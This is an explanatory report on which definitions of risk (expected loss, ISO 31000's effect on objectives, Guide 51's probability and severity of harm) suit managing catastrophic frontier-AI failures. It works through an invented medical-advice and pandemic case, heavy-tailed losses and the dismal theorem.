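# Which definition of risk suits managing catastrophic and unprecedented AI failures

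## What are the competing definitions of risk?

In everyday speech, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen, but insurers, engineers, economists and managers have given the word different technical meanings. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that economists sometimes use it for variability under uncertainty and financiers for uncertainty about the return on an investment, while safety engineers mean the probability of an event taken together with its consequences. These differences usually cause no problems, because people in different fields seldom have to agree on what a risk figure means.

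Several definitions of risk could apply to companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies sell a product, as engineering firms do, and have strategies and targets like any other business. They may also be handling something that could kill a great many people. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding what to do about them. What they assess depends on how they define risk, including whether a missed sales target counts as one, whether a life saved can cancel a life lost, and whether a disaster with a tiny probability deserves more attention than a small harm that happens every year.

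### The wording of the definitions

The word "risk" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates with smoking. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk that smokers face), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), or the probability of such an event (the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%). These senses don't help much in comparing dangers, because none includes how bad the event would be.

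Expected loss, also called expected value, brings severity in by multiplication. An analyst lists the losses that could occur, multiplies the size of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected loss = (probability of loss 1 × size of loss 1) + (probability of loss 2 × size of loss 2) + …

Risk can be defined as expected loss, which is a single number. If an accident that would kill 200 people has a probability of 1 in 100 each year, and nothing else can go wrong, the expected loss is 2 deaths a year. The analyst chooses the unit, and measuring loss in deaths may rank two dangers differently from measuring it in money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected loss is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some risk analysts regard it as the only correct one.

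Managers are more likely to know the objectives-based definition, which involves no arithmetic. It appears in ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and includes three notes on the definition. Under the first, an effect is a deviation from the expected that can be positive, negative or both, and the note covers opportunities as well as threats. If a firm expects to sell 100 machines, selling 130 is as much an effect of uncertainty as selling 70. Under the second, objectives can be of different kinds and at different levels. According to the third, people usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

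ISO defines some of those words separately. A consequence is the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", which brings in objectives a second time. Likelihood is the chance of something happening, in a deliberately broad sense that allows it to be objective or subjective and expressed in numbers or words. Under the scope clause, the guidelines are for managing risk "faced by organizations", so the organisation is the party that stands to gain or lose.

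Safety standards have a separate vocabulary. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain Guide 51 for people who write safety requirements into standards. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as how likely harm is, combined with how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The European Union's AI Act uses the same combination, which is called the harm-based definition in the rest of this report.

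In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A frayed power cable is a hazard even in a locked room, but the probability of harm depends on whether anyone goes in, whether that person touches the cable, and whether a circuit breaker cuts the current in time. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because a buyer might take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

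The harm-based definition does not specify how an analyst should combine probability with severity. It coincides with expected loss if the analyst multiplies them. The analyst can instead keep them separate, much as the United Kingdom's National Risk Register does. According to Touzet and colleagues, the register plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

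Some risk scientists, most prominently Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger, define risk as the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainties. Probability is then one way to describe the uncertainty rather than part of the definition.

### From insurance to ISO 31000

Rausand and Haugen trace probabilistic risk assessment to insurance in *History of Risk Assessment*. Expected loss suits insurers because the average loss per house is fairly steady across thousands of similar houses, even though an insurer cannot tell which will burn. The insurer can stay in business by charging a premium a little above that average.

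The mathematics came from games of chance. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1718), Abraham de Moivre gave the true measure of the risk of losing a sum as "the product of the Sum adventured multiplied by the Probability of the Loss" (reprinted in the blog post *On Risk I*, 2022). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly different history, in which people have calculated expectation values since the 17th century but have called them "risk" only relatively recently. It traces the modern usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), an American analysis of nuclear power plant accidents. Both accounts are probably right. De Moivre already used the word this way, and the reactor study made the usage normal among professional risk analysts.

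Safety engineers settled on defining risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The exact wording was already in the 1999 edition of Guide 51, according to the IEC's online dictionary (Electropedia's *risk* (2013)). The entry includes a warning for translators that the French *risque* can also mean the source of the harm, which in English is the hazard.

The objectives-based definition has a different origin. Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (1995) was a generic guide for organisations of any kind, published by a joint committee that included four insurance bodies, engineers, the Australian customs service and the defence department. The committee wrote that risk management was "as much about identifying opportunities as avoiding or mitigating losses". A consequence could be a loss, an injury, a disadvantage or a gain.

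ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002), a vocabulary for use in every field, also defines risk to cover gains as well as losses, because in finance a shift in exchange rates can produce either. For safety work, which aims to prevent and limit harm, it refers readers to Guide 51. The two vocabularies were meant to coexist, and a committee that deviated from the general one had to make sure its terms conflicted with neither.

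By 2004 the Australian and New Zealand standard defined risk as "the chance of something happening that could have an impact on objectives", as quoted by the safety magazine SHP. While revising the standard that year, the two countries' joint committee decided to push for an international standard instead of making a similar revision in 2009. ISO set up a working group in 2005 and gave it the 2004 text as a first draft, according to the preface of Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009). The group's chairman, Knight (2009), writes in *Transitioning to the New Risk Management Standard* that its terms of reference called for a document that would cover every organisation and every type of risk and help to "maximize opportunities and minimize losses". Purdy (2010) reports in *ISO 31000:2009* that the work took four years and seven drafts and drew comments from hundreds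 of professionals.

The first edition of ISO 31000, published in 2009, had the same step-by-step process for managing risk as the Australian and New Zealand standard, as Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand noted, but it defined risk as an effect rather than a chance. The last of its five notes explained uncertainty as a state of deficient information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. The 2018 edition has no such note, so it defines risk in terms of uncertainty without defining uncertainty.

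Purdy hoped ISO 31000 would begin to resolve the inconsistencies between definitions, and warned that people with their own specialist language would have to compromise. But the safety side kept its harm-based wording when ISO and the IEC revised Guide 51 in 2014, five years after ISO 31000 came out. In *The risk concept*, Aven (2012) saw definitions shift over the previous 15 to 20 years from narrow ones based on probability towards ones based on events, consequences and uncertainties, though expected values still strongly influenced the field. ISO is now preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. Comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's record, *Risk management*, and the 2018 edition was still current in the middle of the year.

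### The concept of risk and its metrics

After decades of disagreement, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the main scholarly association in the field, stopped seeking a single definition of risk. A committee led by Aven began drafting the society's glossary in 2014 and last updated it in 2018. The committee wrote that earlier attempts to standardise the vocabulary had failed, and that experience had shown that agreement on "one unified set of definitions is not realistic". It proposed instead to separate what risk is from the ways people measure or describe it.

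The idea is familiar from medicine. A doctor who takes a patient's blood pressure learns something about the patient's health, and nobody supposes that health is a number in millimetres of mercury. In the same spirit the glossary has one list of qualitative definitions, which state the concept of risk, and another list of metrics. The first list has seven entries, among them the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, the potential for unwanted consequences, and Aven's consequences and associated uncertainties. The list of metrics includes:

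- the combination of the probability of consequences with their magnitude or severity;
- a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, which answers the questions of what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be;
- a triplet of specified consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both, including how strong that knowledge is;
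- expected loss, for example the expected number of deaths in a year, or per 100 million hours of exposure.

The committee wrote, "None of these examples can be viewed as risk itself." Which metric suits a decision depends on the situation. The committee judged that expected loss can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise".

The third metric in that list depends on strength of knowledge, which is a judgement of how well the evidence and assumptions behind a probability support it. Two analysts may both estimate that a pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but the one who counted failures in ten thousand pumps has greater strength of knowledge than the one who guessed.

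If the concept of risk is separated from its metrics, expected loss is a metric, and a safety engineer could use it as a tool without believing that it is what risk means. The harm-based definition is in substance a metric too, since a combination of probability and severity is first on the list of metrics. The objectives-based definition is harder to place. The Society for Risk Analysis says it is open to several interpretations, one of which makes it a special case of the society's own definitions, with consequences seen in relation to objectives.

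Aven led the committee, though, and its scheme suits Aven's own definition because it treats probability only as part of the measurement, not as part of the risk itself. An analyst who thinks risk is expected loss would reject that separation from the start. The separation is still useful because it distinguishes objections to a definition of risk from objections to a bad choice of number for measuring it.

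### Probability and uncertainty

Probability has more than one meaning, and the difference matters for rare disasters. In the frequentist sense, the probability of an event is the fraction of times it would happen if the same situation recurred forever. The true value is generally unknown, so people estimate it from the repetitions they have. This works well for dice, light bulbs and house fires.

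In the subjective sense, a probability is a degree of belief. The Society for Risk Analysis explains that someone who gives an event a probability of 1 in 100 is as unsure of it as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 balls. A second version defines the probability as the price at which the person would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Degrees of belief don't require repetition, so a person can have one about an event that has never occurred. But for such an event, two well-informed people can hold very different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic error, and they have no record of past cases to settle the disagreement.

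A related distinction is between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation within a population. For example, some drivers will crash this year and most will not, and better statistics will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, such as whether a new brake design has a flaw, and testing the brake reduces it.

Decision theorists also distinguish decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are known, from decisions "under uncertainty", where they are unknown or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the clear cases of known probabilities are textbook examples such as dice and coins. In real life almost every decision is made under uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. This does little harm for a component with a long, well-documented record of use, but it can do a good deal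 of harm when the probabilities are experts' estimates of how often a new type of component will fail. In the extreme case, called deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, how they would come about, or their probabilities.

### Why AI failures are hard to assess

Catastrophic AI failures belong near that extreme. There is no record of past ones to estimate a frequency from, and a developer cannot inspect the design for weak points as an aircraft maker would. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to missing knowledge: scant historical data, large gaps in risk analysis, outside researchers' lack of access to the models' inner workings, and the way the models are made. Engineers fit billions of numbers or more to data, rather than assembling parts whose function they understand, and then find out what the model can do largely by experiment.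 Good behaviour in the laboratory is limited evidence of how a model will behave among users and other AI systems that the tests did not include.

The limited knowledge of frontier AI risk goes out of date quickly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. They also see a difficulty for any definition of risk tied to objectives, because developers keep adapting and updating these systems, which makes it unclear when a company knows enough to say what its objectives for one should be. A nuclear regulator can study the same type of reactor for decades, but a more capable successor to a frontier model may be in use before an assessment of that model is finished. Most existing standards for managing AI risk date from when systems were narrower and had a fixed purpose.

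The harm from a catastrophic AI failure would also fall largely on outsiders. De Moivre's gambler risked his own money, and ISO 31000 deals with risks to an organisation's own objectives. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who die will have had no dealings with the company that built it. This is one reason Touzet and colleagues find the objectives-based definition less relevant to advanced AI than the harm-based one. Ziosi and colleagues draw on both ISO 31000 and Guide 51. They take the sequence of steps, from planning to mitigation, from ISO 31000, but give priority to Guide 51 for the content because they consider protecting life the main aim. Developers often monitor dangerous capabilities instead, as a proxy for risk.

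### An invented case

This section applies the definitions to the same made-up example, in which a developer has finished a frontier model and may release it. The figures are also invented, and chosen for simplicity.

Harm A is bad medical advice. People will ask the model about symptoms and doses, some of its answers will be wrong, and about 10 people a year will almost certainly die as a result. Because these deaths would recur, counting them could in time confirm or correct the figure.

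Harm B is a pandemic that the model helps cause and that kills 1 million people. The developer has asked three experts for the probability that it will happen in a given year, and they answered 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 1,000. These probabilities are degrees of belief, since no pandemic of this kind has ever happened.

The model would also do good. Its medical uses, such as catching illnesses that a doctor has missed, should save 50 lives a year.

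The developer's stated objectives are revenue and market share.

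## Does expected value work for rare catastrophes?

Expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is a good guide when the same kind of loss happens many times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of burning down in a year. The expected number of fires is 100, and in about 95% of years the actual number will be between 80 and 120. The owner of one house has an expected loss of a hundredth of a house, but will actually lose either the whole house or nothing.

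In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Samuelson warns that people often misread this law of large numbers, for example by saying that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. If the insurer of houses took on 40,000 instead of 10,000, the typical deviation from the expected number of fires would double from about 10 to about 20, although it would fall from 10% to 5% of the expected number.

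The losses also have to be independent. If all 10,000 houses stand in the same dry forest, one fire could destroy them all, so the insurer can't count on the losses averaging out. This helps explain why the Society for Risk Analysis accepts expected loss for large populations and for individuals but not in other cases. An individual's expected loss of life is the probability of dying. A large population helps only if its members' losses are independent, which they aren't in a pandemic.

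### A tie between two harms

In the invented case, harm A is about 10 deaths a year from bad medical advice, and harm B is a pandemic that kills 1 million people. The middle expert puts the probability of the pandemic at 1 in 100,000 a year, which gives:

- harm A: 1 × 10 = 10 expected deaths a year
- harm B: 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

With the middle of the three experts' figures, the two harms have the same expected loss, so a developer that looks only at expected loss has no reason to treat them differently. Halving either the number of wrong answers about doses or the chance of a pandemic would prevent 5 expected deaths a year. If the medical fix were slightly cheaper, the developer would choose it. Of the other two experts' figures, one would make the pandemic the larger expected loss, and the other would make the wrong answers about doses larger.

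But the two harms would look very different in practice. Harm A behaves like the house fires. Over ten years the expected total is 100 deaths, and the actual total will very probably be between 80 and 120. Harm B has a 99.99% chance of causing no deaths in ten years, and otherwise it kills at least a million people. No year would have 10 pandemic deaths. The average would take hundreds of thousands of years to settle near 10 deaths a year, and the model may be in use for two or three years.

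There is a case for accepting the tie. If both harms fall evenly on a world population of about 8 billion, each adds roughly 1 in 800 million to a person's chance of dying in a given year. So nobody has a personal reason to fear one more than the other, and a death is just as bad when it happens alone. But a developer can study ten separate deaths and correct the model, while a pandemic might kill a million people before anyone found the fault. It would also overwhelm hospitals and kill patients with other illnesses. An analyst could add these effects to the consequences of harm B, but then its expected loss would no longer be 10. Some safety regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

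The tie in expected loss also depends on how long the analyst counts losses. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The count of excess deaths roughly tripled, from 534 to 1,654, as the period after the storm lengthened, because people kept dying as a result of damaged infrastructure. The expected loss from similar hurricanes in the future therefore depends on the period the analyst chooses.

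The systems engineer Haimes, in *Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization*, describes a similar tie between two levels of solvent pollution in groundwater. A concentration of 2 parts per billion with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.2 to the expected value, and so does a disastrous 20,000 parts per billion with a probability of 0.00001. Haimes objects that averaging hides the extreme event, which managers most need to see. He adds that managers are likely to be punished for a single disaster however many good decisions they have made. That explains why managers dislike the average, but it doesn't show that the public should. *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (Haimes, 1992) makes the better argument that a manager has to deal with one specific case, not the average of all similar cases. The same applies to an AI developer releasing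 a single model.

Haimes proposes reporting a second number, the conditional expected value, which is the average loss if the outcome falls within a chosen range. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) divides outcomes into frequent and mild, intermediate, and rare and severe, and calculates an average for each group. If "severe" means more than 1,000 deaths in a year, the developer would report an expected loss of 20 deaths a year for the two harms together, and about 1 million deaths if the outcome is severe. The second figure shows the scale of the pandemic, but it would be the same whether the chance of a pandemic was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, so the developer would have to report that chance as well.

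### Scenarios and risk curves

Instead of adding more averages, an analyst can report the whole range of outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject the formula "probability times consequence" as misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". They describe risk by the set of triplets that the Society for Risk Analysis later included among its metrics:

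R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here, s is the scenario, p is its probability, and x is the damage. The developer's list would have one line for bad medical advice (almost certain, about 10 deaths) and one for the pandemic (1 in 100,000, 1 million deaths).

To turn such a list into a risk curve, the analyst orders the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities from the worst to the mildest. The running total at each scenario is the probability of a loss at least as large as the one in that scenario. The totals form a staircase when plotted against the size of the loss. Kaplan and Garrick smooth it into a curve because each scenario stands for a whole category, as a "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. When the loss is a number of deaths, engineers call the result an FN curve and often draw it on logarithmic scales so that small accidents and disasters fit on one page, according to TU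 Delft's *Risk Curve*, part of an engineering textbook.

The table gives points on the curves for harms A and B. It assumes that deaths from bad advice are independent, so their number varies a little from year to year.

| Deaths in a year | Probability under harm A | Probability under harm B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Almost certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 10 | About 54% | 1 in 100,000 |
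| At least 20 | About 1 in 290 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 30 | About 1 in 4 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1 million | Practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |

On linear scales, the expected loss is the area under the curve. Both areas are 10, but harm A's is tall and narrow, while harm B's is very thin and extends to a million deaths. Expected loss measures only the area, so it doesn't capture this difference in shape. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. They thought one curve was also too little, and wanted a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst was of the probabilities. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

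Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding one line for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and asking what probability it deserves. We always have some evidence about that probability, because we know that nothing on that line has happened yet. This is useful evidence for a type of reactor that has run for decades, but it is very little to go on for a frontier model released last month.

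The risk curves for A and B cross somewhere between 20 and 30 deaths, so A is more likely to cause a small loss and B a large one. Risk curves don't determine which harm is worse, so someone still has to decide how much each matters.

### Heavy tails

Harm B always kills exactly 1 million people, but the size of a real pandemic is uncertain. When very large losses are rare but not rare enough, the distribution has a heavy tail, and the average becomes hard to estimate or stops existing. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, then

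probability of a loss greater than x = 1/x^α

mean loss = α/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1

The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If it is 1.1, the mean loss is 11, although half of all losses are below 1.9. If it is 1.05, the mean is 21, and at 1 or below, the mean is infinite. When the exponent is exactly 1, losses between 2 and 4 are half as likely as losses between 1 and 2 but twice as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Every further doubling adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

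With records of 500 past losses, an analyst could estimate the exponent only to within about 0.05, and a difference of that size is enough to change the mean from 11 to 21. For catastrophic AI failures, there are no past records from which to estimate the exponent.

Wars seem to have tails of this kind. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and found a tail exponent of about 0.67, which implies an infinite mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) reports an apparently infinite mean for pandemic deaths too. The true mean must be finite, because no war or disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb set the limit at the world population, then 7.2 billion, and used a mathematical transformation to estimate the tail with that limit included. For conflicts with at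 least 145,000 deaths, after scaling to the modern population, they calculated a true mean of about 37 million deaths, compared with an average of about 18 million in the recorded conflicts. When the tail is this heavy, past averages are likely to be too low because the worst possible events are mostly missing from the record.

A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but the mean depends on how high the ceiling is. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of two-thirds, counting every loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling gives a mean of 28 with a ceiling of 1,000, 298 with a ceiling of 1 million, and 2,998 with a ceiling of 1 billion.

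This matters less when people know roughly where the ceiling is. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their ceiling from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, the mean rose only from about 37 million to 40 million. But nobody has a comparable figure for a loss that includes the collapse of civilisation or the generations who would never be born.

### Expected utility and the dismal theorem

The tie and the risk curve show that expected loss describes a rare catastrophe poorly, but not that it is wrong to multiply values by probabilities when making a decision. Expected utility, the standard decision rule in economics, also multiplies values by probabilities and adds the results, but its values measure how good or bad each outcome is, which need not be proportional to the number of deaths. Calculating it requires every scenario and its probability, so someone can agree with everything Kaplan and Garrick wrote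 and still decide by expected utility.

Rockafellar and Royset, in *Engineering Decisions Under Risk-Averseness*, mention this as an option for decision makers who want to be more cautious than relying on the average would make them. For example, the developer could raise the number of deaths in a year to the power of 1.2, so that deaths in one disaster count for more than the same number of separate deaths. Harm A would then score about 16 and harm B, the pandemic, about 158, making the pandemic ten times as bad. With a power of 1.5, it would be about 316 times as bad. This breaks the tie, but the answer now depends heavily on the power, which someone has to choose and defend on ethical grounds.

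Expected utility also has trouble with heavy tails. Weitzman (2009) described the problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called his result the dismal theorem. He asked how much a society should give up today to guarantee one small extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people, and in his model its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.

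Suppose that future economic growth follows a bell curve of known width. Disastrous collapses are then so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite. In reality, people have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and it may be greater than they think. When Weitzman allowed for this, the bell curve became one with almost the same middle but fatter tails. As disasters get worse, their probability now falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the expected value is infinite. It remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

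Weitzman accepted that losses have a limit, and he set a floor on consumption based on how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of ruin. But the result then depends on the floor. In his example, a floor at 1% of today's consumption makes an extra unit in the worst case worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now, and a floor at 0.1% makes it worth about a million times as much. Weitzman objected that nobody has good grounds for choosing between such floors.

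Economists disagree about how often the dismal theorem matters. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that it holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. *Testing the dismal theorem* applies a statistical test to estimates from three models of the climate and the economy. The estimates from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it when the model gave the distant future a lot of weight.

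Other critics pointed out that an infinite value for the first extra unit doesn't mean society should give up everything, because later units are worth less. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this assumes people can pass on wealth to the future with certainty, which climate policy can't guarantee. He is convinced instead by a criticism of the utility function, the formula that gives each outcome a value. With a different formula, the infinity disappears even if the tail is heavy. But then society has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, a question Millner thinks economists have neglected.

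If the worst outcome is only finitely bad, a small enough probability makes it negligible. Chichilnisky (2011), in *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*, objects that standard expected utility is insensitive to rare events, however catastrophic, which is the opposite of Weitzman's objection. So expected utility can give catastrophes too much or too little weight, depending on the utility function, and a better risk curve would not settle which function to use.

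### Small probabilities of enormous losses

Multiplying probability by harm does prevent people from dismissing a danger just because it is unlikely. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating an imaginary one, so in Price's view the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the concern aside.

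One of Price's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could cause seals to fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A limit based on expected loss would be much lower, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 deaths, 40 times the total for harms A and B.

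Such scenarios can dominate every decision. Suppose someone tells the developer that the model has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing everyone. That is 80 expected deaths a year, four times the total from harms A and B. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the figure is 0.8 and hardly matters, yet no experiment could tell the two probabilities apart. Someone else could claim that the model has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing human extinction, which by the same arithmetic would be a strong reason to release it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises a reward so large that the victim thinks even a tiny chance of it is worth paying for.

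Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply for AI as a whole, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding about one model, which may add little to the danger. Weitzman, facing the same difficulty, asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He admitted that he did not know the full answer, but refused to treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

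Weitzman suggested asking how much people know that would limit the danger. Astronomers know the orbits of many asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth, so they can be fairly confident that a large impact is very unlikely. With genetically modified crops, he argued, countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and few have taken over. He found no similar reassurance about the climate. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes and thought them less worrying than climate change, though he said this was perhaps little more than intuition. By the same test, harm B deserves more attention than an asteroid with the same expected loss, because the developer has no long record or well-understood mechanism to show that 1 in 100,000 is not far too low.

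## What is wrong with defining risk by its effect on objectives?

Under the objectives-based definition, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so an organisation has to state its objectives before anyone can identify its risks. The definition doesn't require multiplying deaths by probabilities, so it avoids the trouble that expected loss has with rare catastrophes. Starting from objectives is also sensible for most organisations. A hospital that plans to open a new wing in June on a fixed budget can ask what might delay the opening, raise the cost or infect patients, and put all the answers on one list.

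The committee behind ISO 31000 wanted the same approach to work for a hospital, a bank and a mine. Purdy, one of the standard's main authors, defended the standard in 2010 as a simple new way of thinking about risk and wrote that most decision makers seemed to welcome it. Leybourne, who works on project management, reported in *Steve Leybourne's reflections on David Hillson's Risk Doctor briefing* (2011) that at least 25 countries had adopted it within about two years. He saw no realistic option but to use ISO's terms.

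Some critics object to the definition's wording, and others object to tying risk to objectives at all. The second objection matters much more for catastrophes.

### The word "effect"

A month after the standard came out, David Hillson, a specialist in project risk, objected that a risk is not an effect. A delay, an accident or a damaged reputation is an effect, and the risk is the uncertain event that would cause it. Hillson's preferred wording, in *The Definition Debate* (2009), is "an uncertainty that, if it occurs, will have an effect on objectives".

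Hillson thought that managers who think of risk as an effect would concentrate on reducing the harm, while those who think of it as an uncertain event would first try to prevent it. In the invented case, the developer could reduce the harm from a pandemic by paying for vaccine research, or make one less likely by training the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses. Prevention is much better when the alternative is a million deaths, so the definition would have a serious fault if it really led managers away from prevention.

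Defining risk by its effect on objectives probably doesn't steer managers away from prevention. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 lists ways of treating a risk, starting with not undertaking the activity and including removing the source of the risk and changing its likelihood. Hillson's briefing also overstates how new the wording was. It contrasts ISO 31000 with every earlier standard, but its table of ten definitions includes a 2008 British standard with the same wording and two older standards that define risk as a combination of probability and consequences. Leybourne acknowledged that the dispute might be a matter of semantics, because project managers have always considered both an event's likelihood and its effects.

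ISO's explanation of "effect" as a deviation from the expected is harder to defend, because people can expect different things. Matthew Leitch raised this problem in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. In Leybourne's summary, the baseline could be somebody's original best guess, a personal opinion or the result of a statistical model.

Applied word for word, the definition excludes harms like A, the bad medical advice that kills about 10 people a year. The developer expects those deaths, so if 10 people die, nothing has deviated from the expected, and there has been no effect and therefore no risk. Only the variation around 10 would count, typically about 3 deaths either way, and a year with 7 deaths would be a positive effect. If the developer instead takes zero deaths as the baseline, most of the deviation is almost certain, so it is hard to call it an effect of uncertainty. The committee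 presumably didn't mean to exclude such harms, because ISO notes elsewhere in the standard that a consequence can be certain.

For harm B, the pandemic, the baseline hardly matters. The best guess for any year is no deaths, and the statistical average is 10, using the middle expert's probability of 1 in 100,000. A pandemic that killed 1 million people would exceed the first baseline by 1,000,000 and the second by 999,990. Leitch's criticism is correct, but it applies much more to frequent, predictable harms than to catastrophes.

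### The word "uncertainty"

The 2009 edition described uncertainty as a lack of information. That fits the pandemic fairly well, since the three experts disagree because none of them has much information. But "effect of uncertainty" is a strange phrase, because the virus, not the lack of information, is what kills people. Ignorance can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, but that is only one of the things that could go wrong. A charitable reader will take the phrase to mean the effect of events that nobody can predict with confidence, which fits ISO's notes.

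In *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* (2011), Terje Aven reviewed the vocabulary on which ISO 31000 rests and concluded that it failed in several ways to give consistent and meaningful definitions of risk, probability, vulnerability and hazard. Aven returned to the subject in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017).

A vague definition would do less damage if the rest of the standard explained how to assess uncertainty, but Leitch also complained that it contains little on probability, data and models. Under the 2009 edition, decision makers should consider the limits of their data and models, and possible disagreement among experts. That is good advice, but it doesn't explain what the developer should do with three estimates when the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. In the standard's defence, it is a short general guide, and its bibliography refers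 readers to IEC 31010, a separate standard on assessment techniques. A company could follow ISO 31000 whether it used excellent probability models or wrote "unlikely" next to the pandemic, since ISO accepts likelihoods in words.

The geographer John Adams thinks much of the standard has this problem. In *ISO 31000*, an essay on the 2009 edition, he compares its vocabulary to Rorschach inkblots, in which different people see different things. He counted 34 uses of "appropriate" and 33 of "effective" in 26 pages. With a few similar words, the total came to 105, or about four a page. A manager who reads that stakeholders should have "appropriate" involvement doesn't learn how much to give them.

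Adams explicitly exempts the definition of risk from this criticism, however, and objects instead that the definition is a private one. Because it includes good outcomes, it conflicts with ordinary dictionaries and with COSO, an American group of accounting and auditing bodies whose risk management framework covers only events that would harm an organisation's objectives. Adams thinks specialists who use a word in their own way will have trouble talking to everyone else. That matters when the public is in danger, because if a developer reports its "risks" to a government or a newspaper, most readers will take the word to mean danger.

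Adams may have been too generous in exempting the definition from criticism. The standard defines "risk" and "effect", but each organisation chooses its own objectives. ISO's 2009 notes gave financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples. The 2018 notes dropped these examples, and neither edition's definition specifies which objectives an organisation should have.

### Risk without objectives

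Aven's more fundamental objection is that risk can exist where nobody has stated any objectives. A baby asleep in a room with a leaking gas heater is at risk, even though the baby has no plans and the parents may never have stated any goals for the night. A defender of ISO's definition can reply that the family has an unstated objective to stay alive. This answers the objection, but if anything people value counts as an objective, stated or not, then "objectives" no longer refers to an organisation's plans, and the definition loses the link with strategy that made it attractive to managers.

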